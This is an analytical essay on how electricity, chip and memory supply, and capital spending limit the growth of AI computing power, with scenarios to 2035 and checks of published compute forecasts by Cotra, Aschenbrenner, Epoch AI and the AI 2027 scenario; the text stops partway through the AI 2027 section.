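McGeady, Majkut and colleagues (2025) call electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper for the think tank CSIS. Their central idea is "speed-to-power", how soon a site can get electricity for the chips its owner has. They report waits of up to seven years for power in Northern Virginia, and say some cloud companies lacked power for chips they had already bought. Goldman Sachs has also warned that the grid could hold back the industry's growth.

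In April 2025, Epoch AI's researchers also expected companies to find the chips and money for ever larger AI supercomputers but to run into power constraints by 2030, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. But by December, Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman and two colleagues were arguing in an Epoch AI newsletter that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The main argument, as Ostrovsky gives it, is that energy costs little compared with hardware, so a company that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power.

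The prices support the premise. The IEA puts the capital cost of a leading AI data centre, including its chips, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kW, or five to ten times the cost per kW of a nuclear plant by its estimate. The table compares this with the cost of several ways to supply the power. The figure for grid electricity assumes 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| | Cost per kW | Share of a $45,000 data centre |
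|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant, implied by the IEA's comparison | $4,000–10,000 | 9–22% |
| Off-grid solar with batteries and backup (Vernon) | $7,000 | 16% |
| Grid electricity for five years | $4,400 | 10% |

Doubling the price of grid electricity would raise the data centre's five-year cost by about 9%. Vernon's estimate is a couple of years old and includes a tax credit, so a buyer today might pay more. On-site gas needs extra generators, but Vernon puts a gas plant below $7,000 per kW. Even at $7,000, building 70% more capacity than the site needs would cost $11,900 per kW needed, about a quarter as much as the data centre. That could make a profitable data centre unprofitable only if margins were thin.

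Delay costs far more than electricity. Smith and colleagues assume that accelerators last five years. If most of the $45,000 per kW is spent on equipment with that lifespan, a year without power wastes up to $9,000 per kW, more than the cost of Vernon's solar system. This explains why xAI rushed to install turbines, and why McGeady and colleagues put speed above price. Both sides of the dispute agree that AI companies will pay almost any price for early power.

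They disagree about what the money can buy. A company that outbids a utility for a turbine gets power sooner, but the utility then gets its turbine later. The total supply of turbines, like that of ASML's lithography machines, rises only when manufacturers expand. But piston engines, fuel cells, solar panels, batteries and flexible demand can substitute for a turbine, while chipmakers have no alternative to ASML.

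Comparing quantities is therefore a better test than comparing costs. The IEA cites analysts who estimate that memory production can support at most 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. Including switches and cooling, based on Epoch AI's factors, those servers would need 40 GW of site power a year worldwide. If half of them went to the United States, the country would need 20 GW a year, slightly more than the 17.4 GW of connections that Smith and colleagues project. New gas plants would supply less than 10 GW, and the rest would have to come from on-site generators, solar power and spare capacity on the existing grid. That is a lot to arrange, but the country added 51 GW of capacity of all kinds in the year Ma cites, and data centres can use part of it.

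The shortage of chips is likely to limit total computing power through 2027, while the power supply determines where companies can build and which of them have to wait. The largest site has kept doubling every ten months since 2024 despite the warnings, which fits this view. A growing stock of chips in warehouses would be evidence against it, and McGeady and colleagues' report of unpowered chips shows that this can happen to individual companies.

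The cost argument gets weaker as AI grows. If US AI data centres needed 100 GW in 2030 and their demand kept doubling each year, they would need another 100 GW in 2031, about twice the capacity the whole country added in Ma's figures. OpenAI has already urged the White House to aim for 100 GW of new capacity a year. At that scale, AI companies could no longer get their power by outbidding other buyers or using spare grid capacity, and manufacturers would have to start expanding their factories several years in advance.

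## How to combine efficiency, chips, power and money into one growth rate

Computing power cannot grow for long faster than its scarcest input allows. A forecaster can do the same calculation for each input:

growth in computing power sold = growth in the input × growth in computing power per unit of input

Three inputs each limit how fast computing power can grow: the electricity that becomes available for new chips each year, the supply of wafers and memory, and money. The lowest of the three resulting growth rates is the one that can last. Growth in a plentiful input can lag for a few years, because AI companies can take more of that input from other buyers, as they have done with logic wafers. Multiplying the three rates would count the same improvement more than once, because a better chip raises computing power per watt, per wafer and per dollar at the same time.

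### How much electricity the trend requires

The computing power of AI chips sold has been growing 2.5-fold a year. If efficiency grows 1.4-fold a year, the power needed for each year's new chips grows by:

2.5 / 1.4 = 1.8 times a year

Over four years, annual sales of computing power would rise 39-fold. Better efficiency would account for a factor of 3.8, so the number of gigawatts connected each year would have to grow about 10-fold. If developers instead connected the same number of gigawatts every year, sales of computing power would grow only as fast as efficiency.

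| Growth in efficiency per year | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in yearly power additions needed for 2.5-fold growth in sales | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| The same over four years | 16 | 10 | 7 |
| Growth in sales if yearly power additions stay flat | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| Doubling time of sales in that case (years) | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

The last column uses Del Sozzo and colleagues' long-run rate for Nvidia's best GPUs, which includes the one-time gain from the introduction of tensor cores. From the A100 to Rubin, efficiency in 8-bit arithmetic grew 1.30- to 1.36-fold a year. At that pace, the amount of power added each year would have to grow 11- to 14-fold in four years.

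A forecaster needs a starting point to turn these ratios into gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 15 million H100s and needed about 30 GW, including cooling and other equipment. The stock had tripled that year, so about 10 million of those H100-equivalents were new, needing perhaps 18 GW. Extending the trend by a year gives 25 million new H100-equivalents in 2026, needing roughly 30 GW.

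A tenfold increase from there means adding 300 GW for AI in 2030 alone. According to Ma's figures, the United States and China together added 480 GW of power plants of all kinds in a year, much of it solar and wind.

Growth in 2027 looks easier than the average suggests. If sales grow 2.5-fold again that year, they will reach about 62 million H100-equivalents. If half the GPUs are Rubins at their lower power setting and half are B200s, they would need about 40 GW, the most that memory production can support according to analysts cited by the IEA. Efficiency would then nearly double that year because of Rubin's wider tensor cores, but gains in later generations would have to come from something else.

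### How the largest AI supercomputers grew

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) measured the same quantities in real machines. They collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025 and fitted growth rates to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up.

| | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Performance (16-bit) | 2.5 | 2.4–2.7 |
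| Number of chips | 1.6 | 1.5–1.8 |
| Performance per chip | 1.6 | 1.5–1.7 |
| Power | 2.0 | 1.6–2.2 |
| Hardware cost | 1.9 | 1.8–2.1 |
| Performance per watt | 1.34 | 1.25–1.43 |

More chips and faster chips contributed equally (1.6 × 1.6 = 2.6). Multiplying the growth in power by the growth in performance per watt gives 2.7, which is slightly too high because the team rounded the growth in power up. Their more exact figure for power is a doubling every 13 months, or 1.9-fold a year, which gives 1.9 × 1.34 = 2.5.

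The trend describes the top ten machines, and the performance of the single fastest machine grew more slowly, at 1.9-fold a year. xAI's Colossus, the fastest in March 2025, had 57 times the performance of Summit, the US government machine that led in January 2019. This growth was slower because Summit was unusually fast for its time. The data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so a few missing machines could shift the results.

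Performance per watt grew 34% a year in these machines, compared with 55% for Nvidia's best GPUs since 2007. Most of the difference is probably because the series for these machines starts in 2019, when Summit already had GPUs with tensor cores, and so misses the jump they brought. Owners also take time to adopt new chips. Colossus ran on H100s and H200s in March 2025, several months after Nvidia began selling the B200. Power for servers and cooling made little difference, since Pilz and colleagues assumed it was a nearly constant multiple of chip power.

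The team extended these trends to 2030:

| | March 2025 (actual) | June 2026 | June 2027 | June 2028 | June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents (16-bit) | 200,000 | 500,000 | 1 million | 3 million | 20 million |
| Chips | 200,000 | 300,000 | 500,000 | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Power (GW) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Hardware cost ($ billion) | 7 | 14 | 25 | 50 | 200 |

Companies are ahead of this schedule. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026, which the projection doesn't reach until after June 2027. Colossus 2 has 7.5 times the computing power of the first Colossus and needs about 4.4 times the electrical power (1.32 GW with Epoch AI's default factors). Efficiency therefore rose 1.7-fold in 20 months, or 38% a year, which is close to the historical rate, and most of the growth again came from using more electricity.

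The projected costs also look about right. Pilz and colleagues add $10 billion per gigawatt for buildings, so their 1 GW machine would cost $35 billion in all. Epoch AI gives the same total for Amazon's 1.1 GW New Carlisle site, although it had the computing power of only 700,000 H100s.

Memory has so far been scarcer than electricity, which Pilz and colleagues expected to become the main limit. But the 9 GW machine they projected is still a long way off. The largest campuses in Epoch AI's list of planned supercomputers, which is based mostly on 2025 announcements, are 5 GW projects for 2030.

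### How much money the trend requires

Epoch AI calculated how much performance the average dollar spent on AI chips bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. Its fitted trend is growth of 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Sustaining 2.5-fold growth in computing power at that rate requires:

2.5 / 1.49 = 1.7 times as much spending each year

Over four years, spending would rise eightfold. With flat budgets, computing power sold would grow 1.49-fold a year.

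The average hides two very different periods. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then about doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's B200 generation. Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly figures shows how the balance between money and better chips changed:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips (2025 dollars) | $39 billion | $120 billion | $196 billion |
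| Growth in spending | – | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Growth in performance per dollar | – | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Growth in performance bought | – | 3.8 | 3.1 |

In 2024 nearly all the growth came from bigger budgets. In 2025 better value contributed more than extra money did.

Part of that better value came from Nvidia charging less per die. Epoch AI's figures imply that a B200 costs about 1.4 times as much as an H100 but contains two dies instead of one, which makes each die about 30% cheaper. Nvidia's margins leave room for further cuts, but these cannot continue indefinitely. Epoch AI's ratings also include the B300's extra speed in 4-bit arithmetic, which does not count towards H100-equivalents. Spending may therefore have to grow somewhat faster than 1.7-fold to keep H100-equivalents on trend.

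Spending has kept up so far. According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, about 2.9 times their 2024 total, equivalent to growing 1.7-fold a year. Not all of this pays for AI, but AI accounts for most of the increase. Under these plans, the companies would spend about as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, so growth may pause.

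Revenue from AI services must catch up with spending on equipment. If equipment lasts five years and spending stays at $730 billion a year, companies will eventually write off $730 billion a year, and AI services must earn more than that to make a profit. While spending grows 1.7-fold a year, the yearly write-off is only about 45% of current spending, because most of the equipment in use was bought in years with smaller budgets. Profits therefore look better during the boom than they will once spending levels off.

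The signs of demand are strong. Alphabet and Microsoft reported rapid cloud growth in October (Miller, 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*). Anthropic, one of the largest buyers of cloud computing, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But AI developers pay part of their computing bills with investors' money, so cloud revenue does not prove that final customers will cover the cost.

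Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* looks instead at how much AI is used. Google's token count and one estimate of the total across all providers have both been growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as the capacity to produce tokens. These figures mix small and large models and are weak evidence of what users would pay, but nothing in them suggests that chips are sitting idle.

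The size of the economy limits how long spending can keep growing this fast. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so the four companies' capital spending equals about 0.6% of it. At 1.7-fold growth a year, their spending would reach $5.8 trillion in 2030, or 4% of world output if the economy grows 3% a year. By 2034 it would be 30%, more than the share of output the world now spends on all investment. Spending growth therefore has to slow well before then, unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. Once spending grows no faster than the economy, computing power sold can grow about 1.5-fold a year (1.49 × 1.03), and less if performance per dollar also improves more slowly.

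### Do bigger projects slow growth?

In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in an Epoch AI newsletter that growth would slow long before the economy ran out of money. Returns on AI are uncertain, so investors prefer to expand in steps and check the results of one step before paying for the next. Larger steps also take longer, because they require new kinds of construction:

| What a developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time (years) |
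|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

From the first row to the last, investment rises 10,000-fold and lead time by four to five years. From this they derived a rule of thumb that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. They applied it to OpenAI, which then had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would reach a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. With longer lead times, they put the date at around 2035.

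Simply adding the extra lead time to the date doesn't give 2035. A trillion dollars is 67 times $15 billion, or 1.8 tenfold increases, so the delay would be 1.8 years and the date about 2032. The published date makes sense if every yearly round of investment has to wait for the one before it, so that the delays add up:

years needed = n + 0.34 × n² / 2

Here n is the number of rounds, each of which multiplies compute by 2.2, and 0.34 is the extra lead time per round in years. A 67-fold increase takes 5.3 rounds. The formula gives 10.2 years from mid-2025, or late 2035. By then compute would be growing only 1.3-fold a year. If each tenfold increase added four months of lead time instead of a year, which Edelman and Ho also consider plausible, the date would be 2032.

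The result depends heavily on investors waiting to see how one project turns out before the next begins. A company that doesn't wait can keep growing at the old rate, because a constant delay, even a long one, postpones growth without slowing it. Edelman and Ho acknowledge that better ways to predict returns would weaken their argument, as would faster construction, such as xAI's 122-day build of the first Colossus.

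Little of the predicted slowdown had appeared by late 2026. OpenAI's compute should have grown about twofold in the year to mid-2026 under the formula above, but Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. The comparison is rough because these rates cover more than one year and measure spending rather than the value of the stock of compute. The record for computing capacity at a single site doubled every seven months between August 2024 and June 2026, which is 3.3-fold growth a year.

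Lead times for data centres have also held steady. Epoch AI currently estimates 2.1 years for a gigawatt site, within the range in the table. Edelman and Ho gave Meta's Hyperion campus as an example of a slow project, due for completion in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects it to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. That would still be only 2.5 times the capacity of Colossus 2 14 months earlier, a doubling every 11 months instead of every seven.

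The argument holds up better for chip factories. The memory shortage goes back to low investment in 2023 and 2024. This fits the mechanism Edelman and Ho describe, except that the cautious investors were chipmakers, not AI companies. Microsoft has had a smaller delay. It cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion, or about 3%, because outside suppliers were late in delivering data centre capacity.

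A fair test of whether lead times slow growth will take until about 2030. In 2025 no single developer needed a new leading-edge factory, but the industry as a whole now spends enough to need several. If lead times do slow growth, the slowdown should appear first in memory and advanced logic chips and persist even while AI companies have money to spend.

### Why installed compute and sales grow at different rates

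Sales measure the computing power companies buy in a year, while installed compute is what they have running. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of all AI chips sold to date has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, faster than sales, which have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total started from almost nothing, and it still reflects the surge of 2023.

If sales keep growing at a steady rate, growth in the total gradually falls to the same rate. Sales of 25 million H100-equivalents in 2026 would raise the total from 15 million at the end of 2025 to 40 million, a 2.7-fold increase. Sales of 62 million in 2027 would raise it to 102 million, a 2.6-fold increase.

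Growth in the total also slows only gradually when sales stop growing. If buyers bought another 25 million in 2027 and again in 2028, the total would still grow 1.6-fold and then 1.4-fold. Strong growth in installed compute is therefore weak evidence that chip or power supply is still speeding up.

Some chips in the total are no longer running. If operators retire every chip after five years, the computing power they remove each year equals what they bought five years earlier. That is 1% of current purchases when sales grow 2.5-fold a year, which a forecaster can ignore, but 19% when sales grow 1.4-fold a year. When sales are flat, new chips only replace old ones.

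Retiring old chips can help an owner who is short of electricity. If efficiency grows 1.4-fold a year, replacing a five-year-old chip gives 5.4 times as much computing power for the same electricity. An owner who replaces the oldest fifth of the fleet each year can keep computing power growing 1.4-fold a year without using more electricity, but only by buying enough chips each year to use a fifth of the fleet's power capacity.

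Other chips are not running yet. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate future production from memory shipments and warn that data centre construction could delay the chips' use. A delay lowers the growth rate only while it is getting longer. If the average wait between sale and first use grew by three months over a year, the computing power that companies switched on would grow about 2.0-fold that year instead of 2.5-fold.

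### Why capacity for AI agents grows faster

All these growth rates measure computing power in arithmetic operations. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Epoch AI's Li estimates how much work the same chips can do when they run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, so the average unit of computing power could do 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

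The difference comes from memory and links between chips, which Li (2026) includes in the index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. An agent keeps rereading everything it has done so far, so the chip has to fetch a lot of data for each new token. The B300's extra memory and the fast links in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks both help with this.

Epoch AI's article on the compute crunch estimates slower growth, at 3.4-fold a year. It models the time needed for arithmetic and for moving data, and assumes that the slower of the two determines the overall speed. Arithmetic capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and memory bandwidth 4.1-fold, so arithmetic becomes the limit in the long run. The model does not separately account for better links in newer racks, which may explain part of the gap between the two estimates.

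Nvidia's own measurements show a far larger gain. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that a Rubin rack does up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as a B300 rack. Using that figure in the power calculation would suggest that 2.5-fold growth needs only a twelfth as much new electricity as the year before, which is absurd as a forecast of electricity demand.

A forecaster estimating how many agents companies can run should use a measure like Li's. But the 4.6-fold rate is a poor one to extrapolate, because some of it came from moving to 72-GPU racks.

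### Three scenarios to 2035

The scenarios below start from 2026 estimates of 25 million H100-equivalents sold, 30 GW of new capacity and $730 billion in capital spending by the four companies. Their spending stands in for the whole industry's. The scenarios also assume that operators retire chips after five years. In each cell of the next table, the first number is the yearly growth in an input and the second is the growth in computing power per unit of that input.

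| | Trend holds | Power runs short | Spending stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2027–2030** | | | |
| Electricity | 1.8 × 1.4 = 2.5 | 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56 | 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56 |
| Wafers | 1.75 × 1.45 = 2.5 | 1.4 × 1.25 = 1.75 | 1.4 × 1.25 = 1.75 |
| Money | 1.7 × 1.49 = 2.5 | 1.25 × 1.4 = 1.75 | 1.0 × 1.4 = 1.4 |
| Growth in sales | 2.5 | 1.56 | 1.4 |
| **2031–2035** | | | |
| Electricity | 1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5 | 1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32 | 1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32 |
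| Wafers | 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 | 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 | 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 |
| Money | 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5 | 1.15 × 1.25 = 1.44 | 1.03 × 1.25 = 1.29 |
| Growth in sales | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.29 |

The gains per unit slow after 2030 in every scenario, because wider tensor cores, shorter numbers and lower prices per die cannot continue indefinitely. Memory gets no row of its own, so the scenarios assume that its supply keeps up with wafers after 2027. The growth rates lead to these totals:

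| | Trend holds | Power runs short | Spending stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed compute in 2030 (million H100-equivalents) | 1,600 | 370 | 270 |
| Multiple of 2026 | 40 | 9 | 7 |
| Power needed in 2030 (GW) | 650 | 220 | 170 |
| Capital spending in 2030 ($ trillion) | 5.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Installed compute in 2035 (million H100-equivalents) | 16,600 | 1,800 | 1,100 |
| Multiple of 2026 | 410 | 46 | 27 |
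| Power needed in 2035 (GW) | 2,700 | 420 | 250 |
| Capital spending in 2035 ($ trillion) | 12 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

**If the trend holds,** all three inputs are about equally scarce until 2030, so a shortfall in any of them would end the trend. After that, wafers are the limit, because AI already uses most of the advanced ones and its use can grow only as fast as the total supply. In 2035, AI would need about three-quarters as much electricity as the whole world uses today. This scenario is unlikely, but it is a useful check on forecasts that extend the trend.

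If power runs short, developers still add more power each year than the year before, reaching 62 GW in 2030. Connecting sites faster would help only until power additions grew 1.35-fold a year. Beyond that, wafer supply and money would limit sales to 1.75-fold growth, and any extra electricity would go unused.

In the **stalled-spending scenario**, investors hold budgets at the 2026 level until 2030 and then let them grow with the economy. Installed compute still rises sevenfold in four years, because chips keep improving and purchases in 2026 were already very large. If spending crashed, installed compute would grow less.

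Even the third scenario needs more electricity than most forecasts allow for. Ostrovsky's figure of 100 GW for US AI data centres in 2030 is among the highest. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States, so 100 GW there suggests about 140 GW worldwide. The chips sold by the end of 2026 already need about 60 GW. That leaves about 80 GW to add over the next four years, or 20 GW a year, which is a third less than was added in 2026.

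Either those power forecasts are too low, or sales of computing power will soon grow more slowly than efficiency. For 2027, it is more likely that the forecasts are too low, given the chips that manufacturers have already promised to deliver and their customers' budgets. For 2030, it is much less clear. A growth rate between 1.5 and 1.8 is a better central assumption for the rest of the decade than 2.5, because it requires neither a collapse in spending nor a tenfold rise in yearly power additions.

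## How to test AI forecasts that assume exponential compute growth

The first step in testing a forecast of AI progress is to find how much computing power it assumes someone will have, and by what date. The second is to check whether that figure covers one training run, one company or the whole world, because these grow at different rates. The third is to convert the figure into chips and electricity and compare the result with what manufacturers and utilities can deliver. The last is to lower the growth rate and see how much the conclusion changes. If sales of computing power grow 1.5- to 1.8-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, some forecasts are delayed by many years and others hardly change.

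### Converting a forecast into chips and power

Forecasts of training runs usually give a total number of operations. Dividing it by the work one chip does during the run gives the number of chips:

chips = total FLOP / (speed of one chip × utilisation × length of run in seconds)

Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* discusses a run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of the decade. At 40% utilisation, an H100 working in FP16 for three and a half months performs 3.6 × 10²¹ operations, so the run would take 82 million H100s. If the run lasted a year, it would take 24 million.

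Chips sold in 2026 need about 1.2 kW of site power per H100-equivalent. If efficiency improves 1.4-fold a year, the figure falls to about 0.3 kW in 2030. The run would then need 26 GW for three and a half months or 7.5 GW for a year. Training in FP8 would roughly halve both power requirements.

The next table does the same for four forecasts. The oldest is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for the funder Open Philanthropy. The second is *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The third is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024). The last is *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the compute supplement to the scenario AI 2027.

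| Forecast | What it covers | Growth per year | H100-equivalents | Power (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Largest training run | 1.9 after 2025 | 0.5 million in 2025 | 0.6 |
| Aschenbrenner | Largest training cluster | 3.2 | 100 million in 2030 | 100 |
| Epoch AI | Largest training run | 4 | 24–82 million in 2030 | 7.5–26 |
| Dean | World | 2.25 | 100 million in late 2027 | 62 |
| Dean | Leading company | 3.4 | 15–20 million in late 2027 | 10 |

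Aschenbrenner and Dean give their own chip and power figures. The other figures come from the conversion above or from a similar one based on cost.

### Why training runs can outgrow the world's chips

The compute of the largest training run can grow faster than the world's total for a while:

growth of the run = growth of world compute × growth of the run's share × growth of its length

The last two factors have limits. A run cannot use more chips than the world has, and there are good reasons not to let it go on for years.

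Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates how much of the growth in training compute comes from longer training runs. Training compute grew 4.8-fold a year across 42 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest of its time. For the 19 models with known training times, Epoch AI also calculated how much compute the same hardware would have delivered in exactly one year, and this grew only 3.2-fold a year. Most of the difference comes from runs getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute to longer runs, although on a logarithmic scale its growth rates imply closer to a quarter.

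Epoch AI considers training runs much longer than a year unlikely because, while chips and algorithms keep improving, a competitor who starts later can finish at the same time with a better model. Under its most aggressive assumptions about progress, developers should limit runs to six months. On the fitted trends, runs would reach a year in March 2029. The article gives two different 90% intervals for this date, 2028 to 2030 and 2026 to 2036, so the date is rough. If developers allowed runs of up to three years, the trend would reach that limit only two years later, in 2031.

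Leading companies can also take a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from about 100,000 two years earlier. That was 10% to 15% of the chips then in operation. Anthropic had at least a million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together, these three companies and the frontier AI divisions of Google and Meta probably had less than half of the total. The rest ran recommendation systems and other companies' models, among other things.

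So an AI company can increase its computing power without any new chips being made, by displacing other users of existing ones. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

AI companies' room to grow their compute faster than the world total can run out quickly. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling every year after that would require AI companies to more than double their capital spending annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

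A government could use up the same room for growth faster. Epoch AI estimates that a US national project could reach 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027 while spending a smaller share of GDP than NASA did during the Apollo programme. Pooling the country's existing compute would alone bring training runs forward by about a year, but a country can do this only once.

A forecaster who extends a 4- or 5-fold trend in training compute assumes that two one-off gains will continue along with the growth of the chip industry. If both gains stop, training compute grows no faster than the world's total computing power.

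### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used several comparisons with biology, ranging from the computation a human brain does while growing up (about 10²⁴ FLOP) to all the computation animal brains did during evolution (about 10⁴¹ FLOP). Cotra assigned a probability to each comparison and estimated when a developer could afford that much compute. The median date was around 2050, which Cotra moved to 2040 two years later.

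The forecast assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. It also assumed that computing power per dollar would double every two and a half years. Together, these assumptions mean the computing power used in the most expensive run would grow about 1.9-fold a year (1.41 × 1.32).

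At $1.84 an hour per chip, a billion dollars pays for about 210,000 B200s for three and a half months. Those chips need 0.6 GW of power, and by 2030 the largest run would need about 3 GW. Both are well within what companies can build, since single sites already exceed 1 GW.

Cotra's spending assumption has held up well. OpenAI's Abilene site cost an estimated $22 billion to $28 billion. If its equipment lasts five years, using the whole site for three and a half months costs about $1.5 billion, close to the $1.4 billion on Cotra's trend for 2026. Computing power per dollar improved by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, faster than the 32% Cotra assumed.

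A slowdown would weaken this forecast less than the others because it already assumes fairly slow growth after 2025. If compute grew 1.5-fold a year instead of 1.9-fold, a thousandfold increase would take 17 years instead of 11. That delay matters if transformative AI needs close to the amount of compute in the evolution anchor, but it hardly matters if current training runs are nearly enough. The dispute over this forecast is mostly about how much compute transformative AI requires, which studies of chip factories can't settle.

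### Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster

Aschenbrenner extrapolated the growth of the largest training cluster at half an order of magnitude, or 3.2-fold, a year. The cluster grows from about 10,000 H100-equivalents for GPT-4 in 2022 to 1 million in 2026, 10 million in 2028 and 100 million in 2030. Those last three clusters would need 1, 10 and 100 GW of power. The 2030 cluster would cost over $1 trillion and use more than a fifth of the electricity the United States produces. World investment in AI would double every year, from $150 billion in 2024 to $8 trillion in 2030.

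The figures for 2026 are close to Aschenbrenner's forecasts, except for investment. Colossus 2 has 1.5 million H100-equivalents and needs about 1.3 GW. Aschenbrenner expected the industry to ship tens of millions of H100-equivalents in 2026, and the sales trend implies 25 million. He underestimated world investment, expecting about $500 billion, while Epoch AI says total AI capital spending will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion.

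Aschenbrenner sketched a large technology company earning $100 billion a year from AI by about mid-2026, and revenue is behind that figure. *Situational awareness: a two year scorecard* reports revenue of at least $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion to $20 billion for Anthropic in spring 2026. Anthropic was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on this revenue, because investors pay for each tenfold larger cluster only if the last one earned enough.

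The cluster of 10 million H100-equivalents that Aschenbrenner forecast for 2028 will probably be late. Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million in January 2028. If the capacity of the largest site then keeps doubling every 11 months, it will reach 10 million in spring 2029. Developers could reach that total sooner by linking several sites. Using newer data, Epoch AI found that a data centre of the size expected for 2028 could train a model about ten times larger than Aschenbrenner estimated.

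Aschenbrenner's estimate of 100 GW for the 2030 cluster is too high, because he assumed 1 kW per H100-equivalent throughout. With efficiency improving 1.4-fold a year, the cluster's 100 million H100-equivalents would need about 31 GW. But if a power shortage holds sales to 1.6-fold growth, the cluster would contain 27% of the world's AI compute, and building it would cost about as much as the four largest cloud companies' total spending that year.

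Aschenbrenner thinks AGI will probably need a cluster costing $100 billion or less, the size he projects for 2028. He reserves the trillion-dollar cluster for superintelligence, or for AGI if it proves harder than expected. Slower compute growth would delay the $100 billion cluster by a year or two and could put off the trillion-dollar one indefinitely.

### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In a 2024 report, Epoch AI concluded that training compute could probably keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. Unlike Aschenbrenner, it estimated a separate limit for each input. It expected chip factories to supply between 20 million and 400 million H100-equivalents for one run, enough for 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. It also expected between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens of text, image, audio and video data, enough for 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. The target of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP is above the low end of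 both ranges, so even under Epoch AI's estimates, forecasts could not safely assume it would be reached.

Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2022. Fourfold annual growth since then implies a training run of about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in late 2026. Colossus 2 could perform that many operations in five months if its owner used the whole site for one run at 40% utilisation, so the necessary hardware exists. It is unclear whether anyone has used it this way, because the largest developers stopped publishing their training compute.

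A slowdown in chip sales would not rule out the 2030 target. The run would take 5% of the world's compute for three and a half months if the recent trend held, and 22% if power ran short. Spreading it over a year would reduce the 22% to 6% or 7%. But the developer would be using up the remaining gains from longer runs and a larger share of the world's compute, so the next fourfold increase would be much harder.

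### AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by year-end. Dean's compute forecast for the scenario predicted that the world's compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. Better chips would contribute a factor of 1.35 a year, and higher production a factor of 1.65. The table below compares his figures for two year-ends with estimates based mainly on Epoch AI's data.

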